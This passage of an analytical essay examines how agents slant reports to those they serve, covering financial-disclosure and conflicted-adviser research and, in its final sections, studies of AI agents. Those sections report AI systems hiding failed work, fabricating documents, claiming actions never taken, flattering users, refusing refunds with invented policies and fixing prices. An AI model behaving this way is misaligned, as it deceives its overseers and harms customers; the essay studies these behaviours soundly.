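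Managers also adapt their writing to the way others read it. Sean Cao and colleagues (2023) estimated that computer programs downloaded American companies' annual and quarterly reports about 360,000 times in 2003 and 165 million times in 2016. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial writing, and many trading programs came to use such lists. Companies with more machine readers then cut back on those words, compared with negative words that appeared only in an older general dictionary. The effect was stronger among companies that needed outside finance and weaker among those at greater risk of lawsuits. Any test of tone that the trustees applied openly would probably lose value in the same way, because the agents could write to pass it.

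All these researchers needed later earnings, share prices or bankruptcies to find out what the wording had obscured. The differences they found are also averages across thousands of companies, so they are little help in judging any one report.

### When nobody outside checks the controls

Many small American companies are exempt from the separate audit of internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Their managers still have to assess the controls themselves, so researchers can compare self-assessment with an outside check.

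Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) studied control audits at smaller companies and found that auditors had discovered about three-quarters of the unrepaired weaknesses. Managers also tended to rate weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied companies exempt from these audits. They used the traits of companies with known weaknesses to identify exempt companies that probably had weak controls and hadn't reported them. They estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that unrepaired weaknesses reduced future earnings by $719 million and investors took longer to recognize $935 million in lost market value. These costs depend on the estimate of which companies had misreported.

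William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson (2011) were less favourable to control audits. When small companies first had to publish their managers' assessment of their controls, without an audit of those controls, they disclosed many more weaknesses than before. For such companies, a formal management report plus the ordinary audit of the accounts might be enough. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and below the size at which the control rules first applied, and found that the rules made reported earnings more cautious but lowered the market value of small firms.

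The evidence therefore supports an outside check but does not settle whether every company should pay for one. Even the exempt companies had an outside auditor for their accounts and managers who could go to prison for a false certificate, so Kinney and Shepardson's result is not a reason to expect candid self-assessment from an organization with neither.

### AI between managers and owners

Most shareholders don't read the documents closely either. Large investors vote on tens of thousands of proposals each season, according to a summary of *Other People's Votes* carried by EIN Presswire. An investor who studies a proposal pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other shareholder. Many therefore buy recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Critics accuse investors of following this advice mechanically. Some do, but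 *Other People's Votes* argues that most adapt the advisers' policies to their own views and look more closely at the votes that matter most.

Some investors are now leaving proxy advisers. In January 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that JPMorgan Chase's asset-management unit would drop them and use an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ for votes at American companies. The law firm Cooley's post *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes the newspaper's account of a company memo. The unit manages more than $7 trillion, and the AI was to analyse data from over 3,000 annual meetings and send recommendations to portfolio managers. JPMorgan's staff thus still help decide, though a manager who holds hundreds of companies may have little time to question a recommendation.

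This is good evidence that one very large investor replaced its advisers with AI, but weaker evidence of a general change. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (2026) reports that several other large investors publicly broke with the advisers but set up their own review processes, which need not rely on AI. It also measures the advisers' influence on votes on executive pay in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. In 2021, average support was 27.7 percentage points higher when an adviser recommended voting for a pay plan than when it recommended voting against. By 2026 the gap was 19.8 points. The decline began years before JPMorgan's announcement. The gap also overstates influence, since advisers tend to oppose pay plans that many investors would have disliked anyway.

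A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes how proxy advisers are also turning to AI. It reports that a federal appeals court ruled in July 2025 that proxy voting advice is not a "solicitation" under the law that lets the SEC regulate requests for votes. On that reading, Rule 14a-9 covers the managers' proxy statement but not an adviser's summary of it, and it seems even less likely to cover an investor's internal AI platform. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that JPMorgan might take over the gatekeeping role of proxy advisers.

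AI readers could make the managers' documents more useful by comparing every filing with last year's, which investors in Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen's study apparently didn't do, and by comparing one company's explanations with its competitors'. But a program that read only The Fresh Market's filing could not have found the five missing words.

AI may also change what directors hear from managers. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, study this with a mathematical model rather than data. In their model, a chief executive sometimes faces a deal that she can't judge alone. The board could probably help, but asking reveals that she needs help, and a tough board will replace her. Shareholders decide how likely the board is to be tough. If they make it too likely, she won't ask, so they accept a friendlier board to encourage her to do so.

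A private AI adviser gives the manager another option, one that costs almost nothing and that the board can't see. In the numerical example behind the economists' charts, the board could judge 60 per cent of the deals she can't judge herself. Without AI, shareholders do best with a board that has a 50 per cent chance of being tough. If the AI can handle a fifth of the deals she can't judge, shareholders do best when that chance is about 28 per cent. She then keeps her job more often even when a better replacement is available, and the company is worth less. AI that improves her own judgment of deals raises the company's value, though the board still becomes friendlier. Giving directors AI as well only softens the effect, unless it helps them more than it helps her.

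Ferreira and Li assume that the board's advice is still better than the AI's. Otherwise, the chief executive would stop asking for it. That assumption fails at the freight company. Its trustees know nothing about freight, so the agents lose nothing by never bringing them a problem. A human manager who needs the board's help has a reason to be candid apart from rules or honesty, but capable AI agents running a company may not.

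### Which safeguards would be left

Managers' reports are informative largely because writing a misleading one is risky and other people can find out. An AI-run organization would keep some of these safeguards in weaker form and might lose others.

An AI agent can't go to prison and has no savings to lose, so legal liability would fall on people who didn't write the reports. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post about companies whose AI systems modify themselves, explains that directors can still be liable. Under Delaware law, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks to them, and officers have a similar duty in their own areas. But plaintiffs have to show bad faith. Courts dismissed such claims against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into thousands of customers' networks. Directors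 who honestly believed their agents' reports would probably be safe too. The threat of lawsuits might persuade directors to set up proper reporting, but it would have little effect on an agent's choice between words like "consolidated" and "ended".

Outside auditors could still check much of the accounts, because banks can confirm balances, customers can confirm debts, and someone can count the trucks. They would have more trouble finding out why the agents made a decision. Stanford Law School's post warns that systems that rewrite themselves can erase the records linking an output to a decision and to a responsible person, unless the company keeps logs that nobody can alter. One of its examples is a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. Boards usually rely on management to do technical audits, and managers can't audit records that no longer exist.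 Another problem is who should choose and pay the checker.

Comparable figures would be the easiest safeguard to keep. Accounting rules make thousands of companies measure revenue and debt in similar ways and report earlier years' figures beside the latest ones, and AI agents could easily follow those rules. Trustees could also compare their company's accident rates and insurance premiums with those of other companies. They couldn't do the same for maintenance checks, because no competitor publishes how many worn brake sets its mechanics caught before a long run. If competitors used agents built on the same model, the agents might all drop the same checks, and the company would look normal beside its competitors.

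Whether an AI-run organization's reports have hostile readers would depend on who owns it. A listed company run by AI would still attract short sellers, who profit when its share price falls, as well as rival bidders and lawyers looking for a case. The freight company belongs to a family trust, so no outsider gains by proving the spring report wrong.

Even a determined reader needs another source to compare with the official account. Morrison could expose the company's summary of the e-mail because someone outside the company, Berry's lawyer, had written the e-mail itself. If the same agents had written both, the only sign of trouble might have been Apollo's own description of a telephone call.

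## What happens when advisers profit from the choice they advise on?

A woman who asks a financial adviser where to put her savings usually hears from one person, in private, whereas thousands of people read a public company's filings, and some of them are hostile. The adviser may earn more if she chooses one product over another. He picks the few products she hears about, describes them and recommends one, and the company that sells it pays him a commission. When she signs, her consent makes the sale legitimate, and if she complains later, the seller can point out that she agreed.

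The adviser does much the same job as the freight company's reporting agent and also needs the client to agree. Advisers are easier to study, because researchers can send them a client with scripted needs and see what they recommend buying.

### Clients with a script

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar trained people to visit financial advisers in Boston as ordinary clients and present different portfolios. Some portfolios contained a mistake that suited the advisers, such as returns-chasing, which means moving money into funds that have recently done well. Others ran against the advisers' interests, for example by holding index funds, which copy a whole market and charge very low fees. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often encouraged those that were profitable for them. They pushed actively managed funds, which charge more,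 even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio that probably needed no change.

It is often debatable whether advice is bad. In a 2011 study for the European Commission, mystery shoppers made 1,200 visits to advisers, and the researchers classed almost 60 per cent of the advice as unsuitable. But Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) point out in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* that the researchers counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky. Under standard economic theory, most savers should own some shares.

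Anagol and colleagues therefore chose a market where one product was plainly better. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance adds a savings plan and costs far more for the same cover. They calculated that an Indian customer who bought term insurance and put the difference in premiums in a savings account could get more than six times the value of a whole life policy. Agents still had a financial incentive to recommend whole life. At one bank that sold MetLife policies, first-year commission could reach 35 per cent of the premium on whole life, compared with 25 per cent of the much smaller premium on term.

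In sixty pilot visits, customers sent by the researchers described needs that term insurance would meet, and agents gave the right advice 9 per cent of the time. The main experiment randomly varied what the customers said. Some said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, which calls for term insurance. Others said they lacked the discipline to save, which might justify whole life. Each customer also said they had heard that one of the two products was good, but it wasn't always the one that suited their stated need.

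Of the agents who met customers needing term insurance, 5 per cent recommended only term and 74 per cent recommended only whole life. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term in their recommendation if the customer needed it, and 10 points more likely if the customer had heard it was good, so a customer's opinion influenced them about as much as her needs did. Agents went along with mistaken customers even when correcting them would have earned a higher commission, presumably because people who are told they are wrong may not buy anything.

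Most of the agents who did tailor their advice to the customer recommended a term policy in addition to whole life, not instead of it. Customers could therefore learn little from the advice about which product they needed, because agents recommended whole life to most of them either way. An approval based on such advice has the same weakness as the trustees' spring vote.

Some agents also said things that a ban on false statements would have caught. One asked a customer who wanted term insurance whether he was planning to kill himself, and another sold a whole life policy as term. But an agent could do most of the harm by talking about savings and never mentioning the cheaper product. Customers who showed they knew the different types of policy were 10 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation that included term, so those who knew least about what to ask were harmed the most.

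### One commission comes into the open

On 1 July 2010, the Indian insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked plans, a kind of whole life policy that invests the customer's savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges, so the only new information for customers was how much of those charges went to the agent.

Anagol and colleagues sent customers to ask about these plans just before and just after the change. Agents recommended a unit-linked plan in 80 to 90 per cent of visits before the change and 40 to 65 per cent after it. Adjusting for differences between the visits, the researchers estimated a fall of about 19 percentage points. Agents switched to recommending ordinary whole life policies rather than term insurance. Whole life policies also paid high commissions, and agents had no duty to disclose them. Customers who followed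 the new advice therefore still bought a poor product, and knew less about the agent's pay than they would have if they had bought a unit-linked plan.

The comparison is imperfect because, after the change, more of the visits were to agents of the state-owned insurer and the settings were different. Among private insurers' agents alone, the fall could have been due to chance. But the drop came in the first weeks of the new rule rather than gradually, so the rule is the likely cause.

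The freight company's agents could do the same. If the trustees demanded a full account of every change filed under "Safety", the agents would have a reason to file changes under "Efficiency", where the brake inspection was already filed. Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules should cover every product that can stand in for another. Even then, disclosure helps only if the client knows what to do with the information.

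### Does a warning repair consent?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure appeals because the client can learn of the adviser's interest, adjust for it and make up her own mind, while the adviser carries on much as before.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which participants guessed the value of jars of coins they saw only from a distance. Before each guess, an adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about their incentive and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew of the conflict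 discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, so their guesses were still slightly higher than those of guessers who didn't know.

The researchers give two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. One is moral licensing, in which advisers who have given fair warning feel they have done their duty and are free to push their own interest. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who wants a client to settle on $20, and expects her to discount the figure by a fifth, will say $25. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

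The coin-jar task also makes discounting advice look easier than it usually is. A guesser who distrusts a figure can lower it. The trustees could have lowered the $310,000 saving too, but they couldn't have adjusted for fourteen worn sets of brakes that weren't in the report.

People may also follow advice that they have stopped trusting. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports an experiment with 120 pairs of strangers recruited in Pittsburgh. One member of each pair recommended one of two dice games, and the other then chose between them. Game A was clearly better, since 98 per cent of people in an earlier test had preferred it. Some advisers got a roll of the die whatever their partner chose. The rest got one only if their partner chose game B, and some of these had to disclose this in writing. The choosers could see the prizes for both games and chose while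 the adviser watched.

| Adviser's position | Pairs | Advisers who recommended the worse game | Choosers who took the worse game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 27 | 7% | 7% |
| Conflict, not disclosed | 52 | 77% | 42% |
| Conflict, disclosed | 41 | 88% | 76% |

The difference between 77 and 88 per cent could be chance, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that disclosure makes advisers worse. But choosers who knew about the conflict took the worse game far more often, even though they trusted the advice less and liked their choice less. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning but sounds like a request for a favour, and people who would cross the street to avoid a beggar often give when asked directly.

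The same researchers later described a second source of pressure. In a survey they recounted in the Los Angeles Times, passengers could take a lottery that few of them wanted. With no advice, 8 per cent took it. When a man advised them to take it, 20 per cent did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they did, 42 per cent did. Passengers said turning him down would have implied they thought the bonus had swayed him. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain call this discomfort *Insinuation Anxiety*, the title of their 2018 article. It would affect even a client who doesn't care whether her adviser gets his bonus.

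The dice experiments also identified four conditions that reduced the pressure even though the conflict was still disclosed. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when the adviser and the chooser didn't both know that the other knew about it, when the chooser could change her mind later, and when she could decide in private.

Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020) review them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and write that feedback, sanctions and professional norms, which many laboratory experiments leave out, may reduce the harm. But they also argue that disclosure has worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to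 protect. To their surprise, disclosure still led to self-serving advice that clients found hard to detect. Deck and Tracy suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers have to compete for clients.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even raise trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the post more persuasive. The effect shrank when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant.

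Disclosure seems more likely to work when it describes the product rather than the adviser's incentives. Anagol and colleagues cite a study in which payday borrowers, who take small and very expensive loans, borrowed less after seeing what the fees added up to over time. Those borrowers had the number they needed, so they didn't have to guess how far a lender's motives had coloured his advice. A comparable notice for the trustees would state the number of worn brakes and leave out the agents' incentives.

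### Advisers who take their own advice

Most discussion of conflicted advice assumes that advisers know their advice is poor. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021) by examining the personal investments of a large group of Canadian advisers. Like their clients, the advisers traded often, chased returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Their own investments lagged by about 3 per cent a year after fees, similar to their clients'. The advisers kept buying such funds after leaving the industry, which suggests that they hadn't bought them only to convince clients.

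The advisers' clients heard sincere opinions and lost money anyway. Disclosure wouldn't have helped much. An adviser who truthfully added that he owned the fund would probably have sold more of it, because clients might have concluded that he knew something special about it. Sah and colleagues make a similar point in their dice study.

Agents' ignorance seems to play a part in India too. The published version of Anagol, Cole and Sarkar's study (2017) added a survey of agents and attributed the poor advice to both commissions and the agents' limited knowledge of the products. The official study guide for new agents taught that nothing else could replicate whole life insurance. According to a more recent survey in the Deccan Chronicle's *Majority of life insurance customers say agents prioritize commissions over their needs*, 60 per cent of Indian agents didn't understand the internal rate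 of return, a standard measure of what a policy earns each year, but 89 per cent believed that their customers fully understood what they had bought.

The commissions could still be partly to blame. A company that earns more from expensive products has little reason to correct agents who believe in them, and agents who stop believing may quit. Money can therefore shape what a whole profession thinks without any adviser lying. For the trustees, this means that an honest adviser can still be a bad source. If the reporting agent sincerely regarded brake defects as clutter, removing its reward for approved reports might not change that view.

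### Duties and bans

Governments have gone beyond disclosure by imposing stricter duties on advisers and by banning the payments. For years American brokers only had to recommend "suitable" investments, a standard that *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) by ideas42 calls vague. The behavioural research group, which worked on the Boston study, cites research that put the cost of conflicted advice at $17 billion a year. In June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest replaced the suitability standard for ordinary customers. Brokers must now act in the customer's best interest, disclose their conflicts and limit some of them. Firms may still pay commissions, but they may not run short sales contests for particular products. The rule's effect is hard to measure because it reached every broker on the same day, a few months into the pandemic.

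The US Labor Department tried to go further for retirement savings. In 2016 it issued a rule that would have made many more advisers fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put the client first. The economists Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales of high-cost variable annuities fell by 52 per cent after the department proposed the rule, a far larger response than most disclosure studies report. Variable annuities are retirement products whose payments depend on how investments perform. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, and two federal judges in Texas suspended its successor in July 2024, before it could take effect.

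At the start of 2013, the United Kingdom banned advisers from taking commission on new investment advice from the companies whose products they recommend. Advisers must instead charge clients an agreed fee. A review for the regulator by the consultancy Europe Economics found in 2014 that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions. But clients could now see the price of advice, and fewer people bought it. In 2016 a joint review by the Treasury and the regulator reported that customers bought about two-thirds of retail investment products without advice, up from about 40 per cent before the ban. Some of them may have preferred to buy online.

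The ban removed a motive for recommending expensive funds but did not itself change what advisers believed about them. If British advisers thought like the Canadian ones, many would go on recommending those funds for a flat fee, although the higher qualification requirements that came with the ban may have changed some minds.

In economic theory, mandatory disclosure and caps on commissions can have unintended consequences. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) argue in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* that commissions also make advisers respond to differences between suppliers. A company that can provide a good product cheaply can afford to pay more for a recommendation, which may steer some clients towards it. In the same economists' *Misselling through Agents*, disclosure can help even if clients don't discount advice correctly, because it changes how a firm pays its agents. Left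 to regulate itself, a firm sets its standard of suitability too low. If customers can see how it pays its agents, the firm can reassure them and charge more by paying agents less for each sale, so it has a reason to raise its standard. The trustees might learn more from how the developer of their agents rewarded them in training than from any statement the agents make about themselves.

### A report that warns about its own bias

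The freight company's agents could print a notice at the top of every quarterly report that reads, "An AI system wrote this and may understate problems with its own decisions." The notice would be true, but its likelihood ratio is 1 because a drifted company could print it as easily as a faithful one. The trustees also still wouldn't know which lines to doubt. If they discounted everything equally, they would trust the fuel prices too little and still not learn about the missing brakes.

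Some problems with human advisers may not apply to AI agents. The agents get no bonus that a trustee might feel bad about denying them, and moral licensing is a theory about people. Exaggeration is more of a worry because it can happen without a conscience or even a plan. If trustees approved fewer reports once the notice appeared, and the agents kept adjusting to whatever had won approval before, the reports would become rosier until the approval rate recovered. Trustees who spend four minutes on an item might also take the notice as a sign of candour.

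The agents could give a more specific warning, such as "This report leaves out fourteen worn sets of brakes found at the depots." That would be valuable, but it would give the trustees the missing fact rather than warn them about bias. An agent can give such a warning only about omissions it recognises as important, and the sincere advisers in Canada wouldn't have thought to warn anyone about their funds.

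Someone outside the company could write a better notice by comparing past reports with what mechanics had found. It might state that over the past two years the reports had mentioned, say, one worn brake set in ten. The trustees would then know how large the gap was and where to look, which they could not learn from the agents' own notice. They could also vote without the reporting agent on the call and confirm the vote a week later, as the dice experiments suggest. This takes little effort and gives a doubtful trustee time to telephone a depot.

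## Do AI systems slant what they tell the people they report to?

The developer of the freight company's agents rewarded some of their behaviour in training, and those rewards can shape what the agents report, much as a commission shapes what an adviser recommends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people whose ratings guide training often see only part of the model's work. An agent may search the web, edit dozens of files and run several programs, while the rater reads a short account of the result.

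### Rewards for what the rater can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a model learns under these conditions. In one of their examples, an agent has to install a driver on a user's computer and then a larger program that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. The agent can try to install the program normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can add a command that keeps errors out. It can also stop after installing the driver. The log is the same whether the agent hides a failure or stops early, and it mentions only the driver.

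Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing the larger program earns another 10, while a failed attempt at the larger program loses 5. Hiding the failure loses 1 more, because the user minds not being told. Assuming that half of attempts succeed, the table compares the true average value of each choice with its apparent value to two raters, who disagree about how likely it is that a log ending at the driver hides a failure.

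| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value to a rater who suspects a hidden failure at 10% | Apparent value to a rater who suspects one at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| Attempts the program and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts the program and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

With the trusting rater, training favours hiding errors, because a failed attempt with its errors hidden looks like a sensible decision to stop. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The rater scores the honest log higher only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 83 per cent. If the user considered a hidden failure no worse than an open one, even a rater who was 99 per cent sure of a hidden failure would not score the honest log higher. Raters therefore have to penalize hiding a failure as well as the failure itself.

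Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the larger program installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, because an open attempt at the larger program is worth −2.5 on average. But the very suspicious rater values stopping at −4.4, so training favours the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, giving up real value to avoid looking worse than one is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next week's. Trustees who treated every silence as a sign of a hidden problem might get a forty-page report, and perhaps a few unnecessary inspections done only so that they appear in the log.

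The researchers prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best, the behaviour this kind of training favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited feedback from raters who tend to prefer whatever looks better to them. Training can do better if it allows for what the rater couldn't see. In four small tests, a version that did so found the best action three times, though the researchers put one of these down to luck. In the other test it still hid errors, because the ratings weren't enough to determine whether the user valued a success with the error messages switched off as much as an ordinary one.

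The trustees are in a worse position than the principal in this model. In the model, the computer generates the log and the agent can only suppress entries, whereas the freight company's reporting agent writes the whole document and so could also include false statements. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them that the savings are growing, but they leave such cases out of the analysis.

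Experiments also found the effect in ordinary training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people judged models' answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were correct, though nobody had intended this. On programming tasks, they wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had devised. Their code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. Since then, some developers have trained models specifically not to deceive, so later experiments are a better guide to current systems.

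### Hiding things to help

An agent might also withhold information because it wants what the trustees want. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an imaginary assistant that fully shares a person's goals, although at first only she knows what they are. They find three reasons it might show her less than it could, even when showing her more would take no extra effort.

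One reason an assistant might hide information from its user is that it knows something she doesn't and has no other way to tell her. Suppose she wants to install a program that comes in ten versions. She can see which versions are available, but only the assistant can see which ones work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, it does best to delete the incompatible versions from her list, so that any version she picks will work.

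Another reason to mislead her is to find out what she wants. If she has to choose between two similar computers, the assistant might make one look like a different type, so that it can learn from her choice which type she prefers for later jobs. This goes beyond leaving things out, because the assistant shows her something false.

The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability, and she is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference is small. A long manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. With the summary she treats the difference as 4 points and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual she earns 3.86, because she sometimes picks the wrong setting when the difference is only 1 point.

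The first two reasons disappear if the person and the assistant can freely exchange any message. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this describes real life, where messages take time to read and the two sides sometimes misunderstand each other. In their simulations, an assistant that knew more than the person had more to gain from hiding things. The freight company's agents know almost everything about its operations, and the trustees spend four minutes on an item.

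So leaving 199,940 entries out of the spring report is not in itself a sign of drift, since a faithful agent would have had to leave out nearly as many. A shortened list is more useful to a reader who knows the rule behind the omissions. If the person choosing a program knows that the assistant deletes only incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. The researchers prove that there is always a best solution in which the assistant's overall rule, once she knows it, keeps nothing useful from her. The trustees, however, have never seen the rule the agent used to choose its sixty entries.

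### When the work fails

AI agents could mislead the people they report to by inventing things, leaving things out, or describing things too favourably. They could also simply be wrong. Researchers have the best measurements of what happens after an agent fails at a job.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 widely used models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, having made the tasks impossible without telling them. The instructions were ordinary and did not pressure the agent to claim success. The researchers then checked whether the agent's final answer disclosed the problem. They counted an agent that guessed or made up a document as honest if it gave some hint of having done so.

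| What went wrong | Average share of runs in which the agent hid it | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file wouldn't open, but one with a similar name would | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the document | 72% | 30% and 97.5% |
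| The document didn't exist | about 60% | 0% and 82.5% |

In the third case, the agents answered from the wrong file as though it were the right one. When they couldn't download a document, they wrote their own and saved it under the requested name in 22 per cent of runs. They did the same in about 45 per cent of runs when the document didn't exist. Some then analysed the made-up document as if it were the original.

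Ignorance doesn't explain most of this. In the runs that Guo and colleagues examined closely, the agents' logs contained entries such as "No results found!", followed by a definite answer. The researchers suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that an agent can treat a failed tool as a minor problem because the failure produces only a brief line of text. They don't assume that the agents planned to deceive, but the effect on the person reading the answer is the same either way.

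Many of the tasks demanded a reply in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. When the researchers dropped that requirement for three of the models, the share of hidden failures fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. A one-line entry under "Efficiency" similarly leaves a reporting agent little room to mention a problem. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also cut the share of hidden failures, from 64 to 25 per cent for one model, from 78 to 30 for another and from 83 to 50 for a third.

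Newer models weren't always more open about failures. GPT-5 hid the broken file reader in 62.5 per cent of runs, while the older GPT-4.1 did so in 27.5 per cent. But GPT-5 never hid that a document didn't exist. It often wrote a substitute and labelled it as synthetic, probably because OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception. Training can evidently improve how an agent reports one kind of failure without improving how it reports others.

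These rates limit how much a principal can learn from an agent's report of success. Suppose an agent finishes nine jobs in ten, always reports those correctly, and reports 62.5 per cent of its failures as successes. Its report of success raises the chance that the job is done from 90 per cent to only about 93.5 per cent. If it reported a quarter of its failures as successes, the chance would rise to about 97 per cent.

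*DecepEval* (2026) tested agents on three kinds of task and found more deception in all three when the instructions urged them to report success than when the instructions were neutral. In one case, an agent had to verify independently that someone's access had been revoked before marking the job complete. It correctly noted that it couldn't reach the system and didn't know whether the access was still active, but the instructions urged it to report success anyway. In another, the instructions warned that an honest report of unchanged code would bring an immediate penalty, and the agent overstated how much it had fixed even though it understood the defect. A company that sets its agents a quarterly savings target may be applying similar pressure without meaning to.

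### What users notice

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents behave outside experiments by analysing 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. An AI classifier identified 6,623 reported failures in how agents had carried out their work, excluding complaints that a task was too hard for them. In 17.3 per cent of these failures, the agent had misrepresented something, and in 10.3 per cent it had reported actions that it never took. One user found that an agent had updated only 14 of the 15 files it claimed to have updated.

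These are shares of complaints, not of all the work agents do, and people are more likely to post about striking failures. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each of them descriptions of five kinds of failure. The most familiar were yielding to the user against the evidence, which 15 of 17 people had experienced, and flattering the user, which 13 of 16 had. Each made up less than 1.5 per cent of the Reddit complaints. When the researchers first asked participants to recall a failure unaided, nobody mentioned flattery.

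Favourable wording is therefore probably the most common kind of slant, although the survey groups were small and most of the favourable wording was about the user's ideas, not the agent's own work. Users may not object to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which flattering models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users preferred and trusted those models. It warns that people who become worse at overseeing AI systems may then supply the feedback that developers use to train the next ones.

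Complaints can't reveal how often agents leave things out, because users can't post about omissions they never learn of. Mittal and colleagues sorted failures into 23 categories, and none is specifically for a true report that omits something important. Participants in the survey also thought that the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. The freight company's trustees might complain about their agents' jargon, but not about the fourteen worn sets of brakes, because they wouldn't know about them.

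### Honest mistakes

Some false reports are just errors. *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small Indian general store in which one AI model played the manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper as four separate agents. The manager could look up the cash, stock and net worth, but depended on the other agents to learn what had happened during the day. The researchers compared the cashier's sales report with the true total on each of 30 days, and ran the month three times for each of four models.

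Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 reported the sales exactly every day. The other two models got them wrong on 6 per cent and 27 per cent of days. The worst report was off by 16,854 rupees, about a sixth of what a competent shopkeeper, simulated with fixed rules, would earn in a month. One helper reported a payment of 10,000 rupees that no agent in the shop could have made, and the bookkeeper contradicted it that night.

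The researchers scored whether a report was false but not whom the falsehood favoured, so some of these errors may have been slanted. But the two models with inaccurate reports also ran their shops badly, and on average those shops ended the month worse off than a shop with no manager, so the errors look more like incompetence than deliberate slanting. The problem may shrink as models improve, and checks for carelessness, such as comparing one agent's figures with another's, can catch some of the remaining errors. Guo and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to incompetence, because capable models hid failures that their own logs recorded.

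### Good figures and bad conduct

A report can be accurate and still mislead its reader about how the business made its money. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses. They had 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and some snacks. The models' goal was to maximize profit, and the researchers neither told them to cut corners nor forbade it.

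According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, invented company policies to avoid accepting returns, and agreed with competitors to fix prices. They also paid for the computation they used, so thinking cost them money, and some began dismissing most refund requests, often without review. The agents deceived customers, not the owner. But the researchers discovered the deception by reading the agents' internal reasoning and e-mails, and an owner who looked only at the closing balance would have seen a good year without learning of it.

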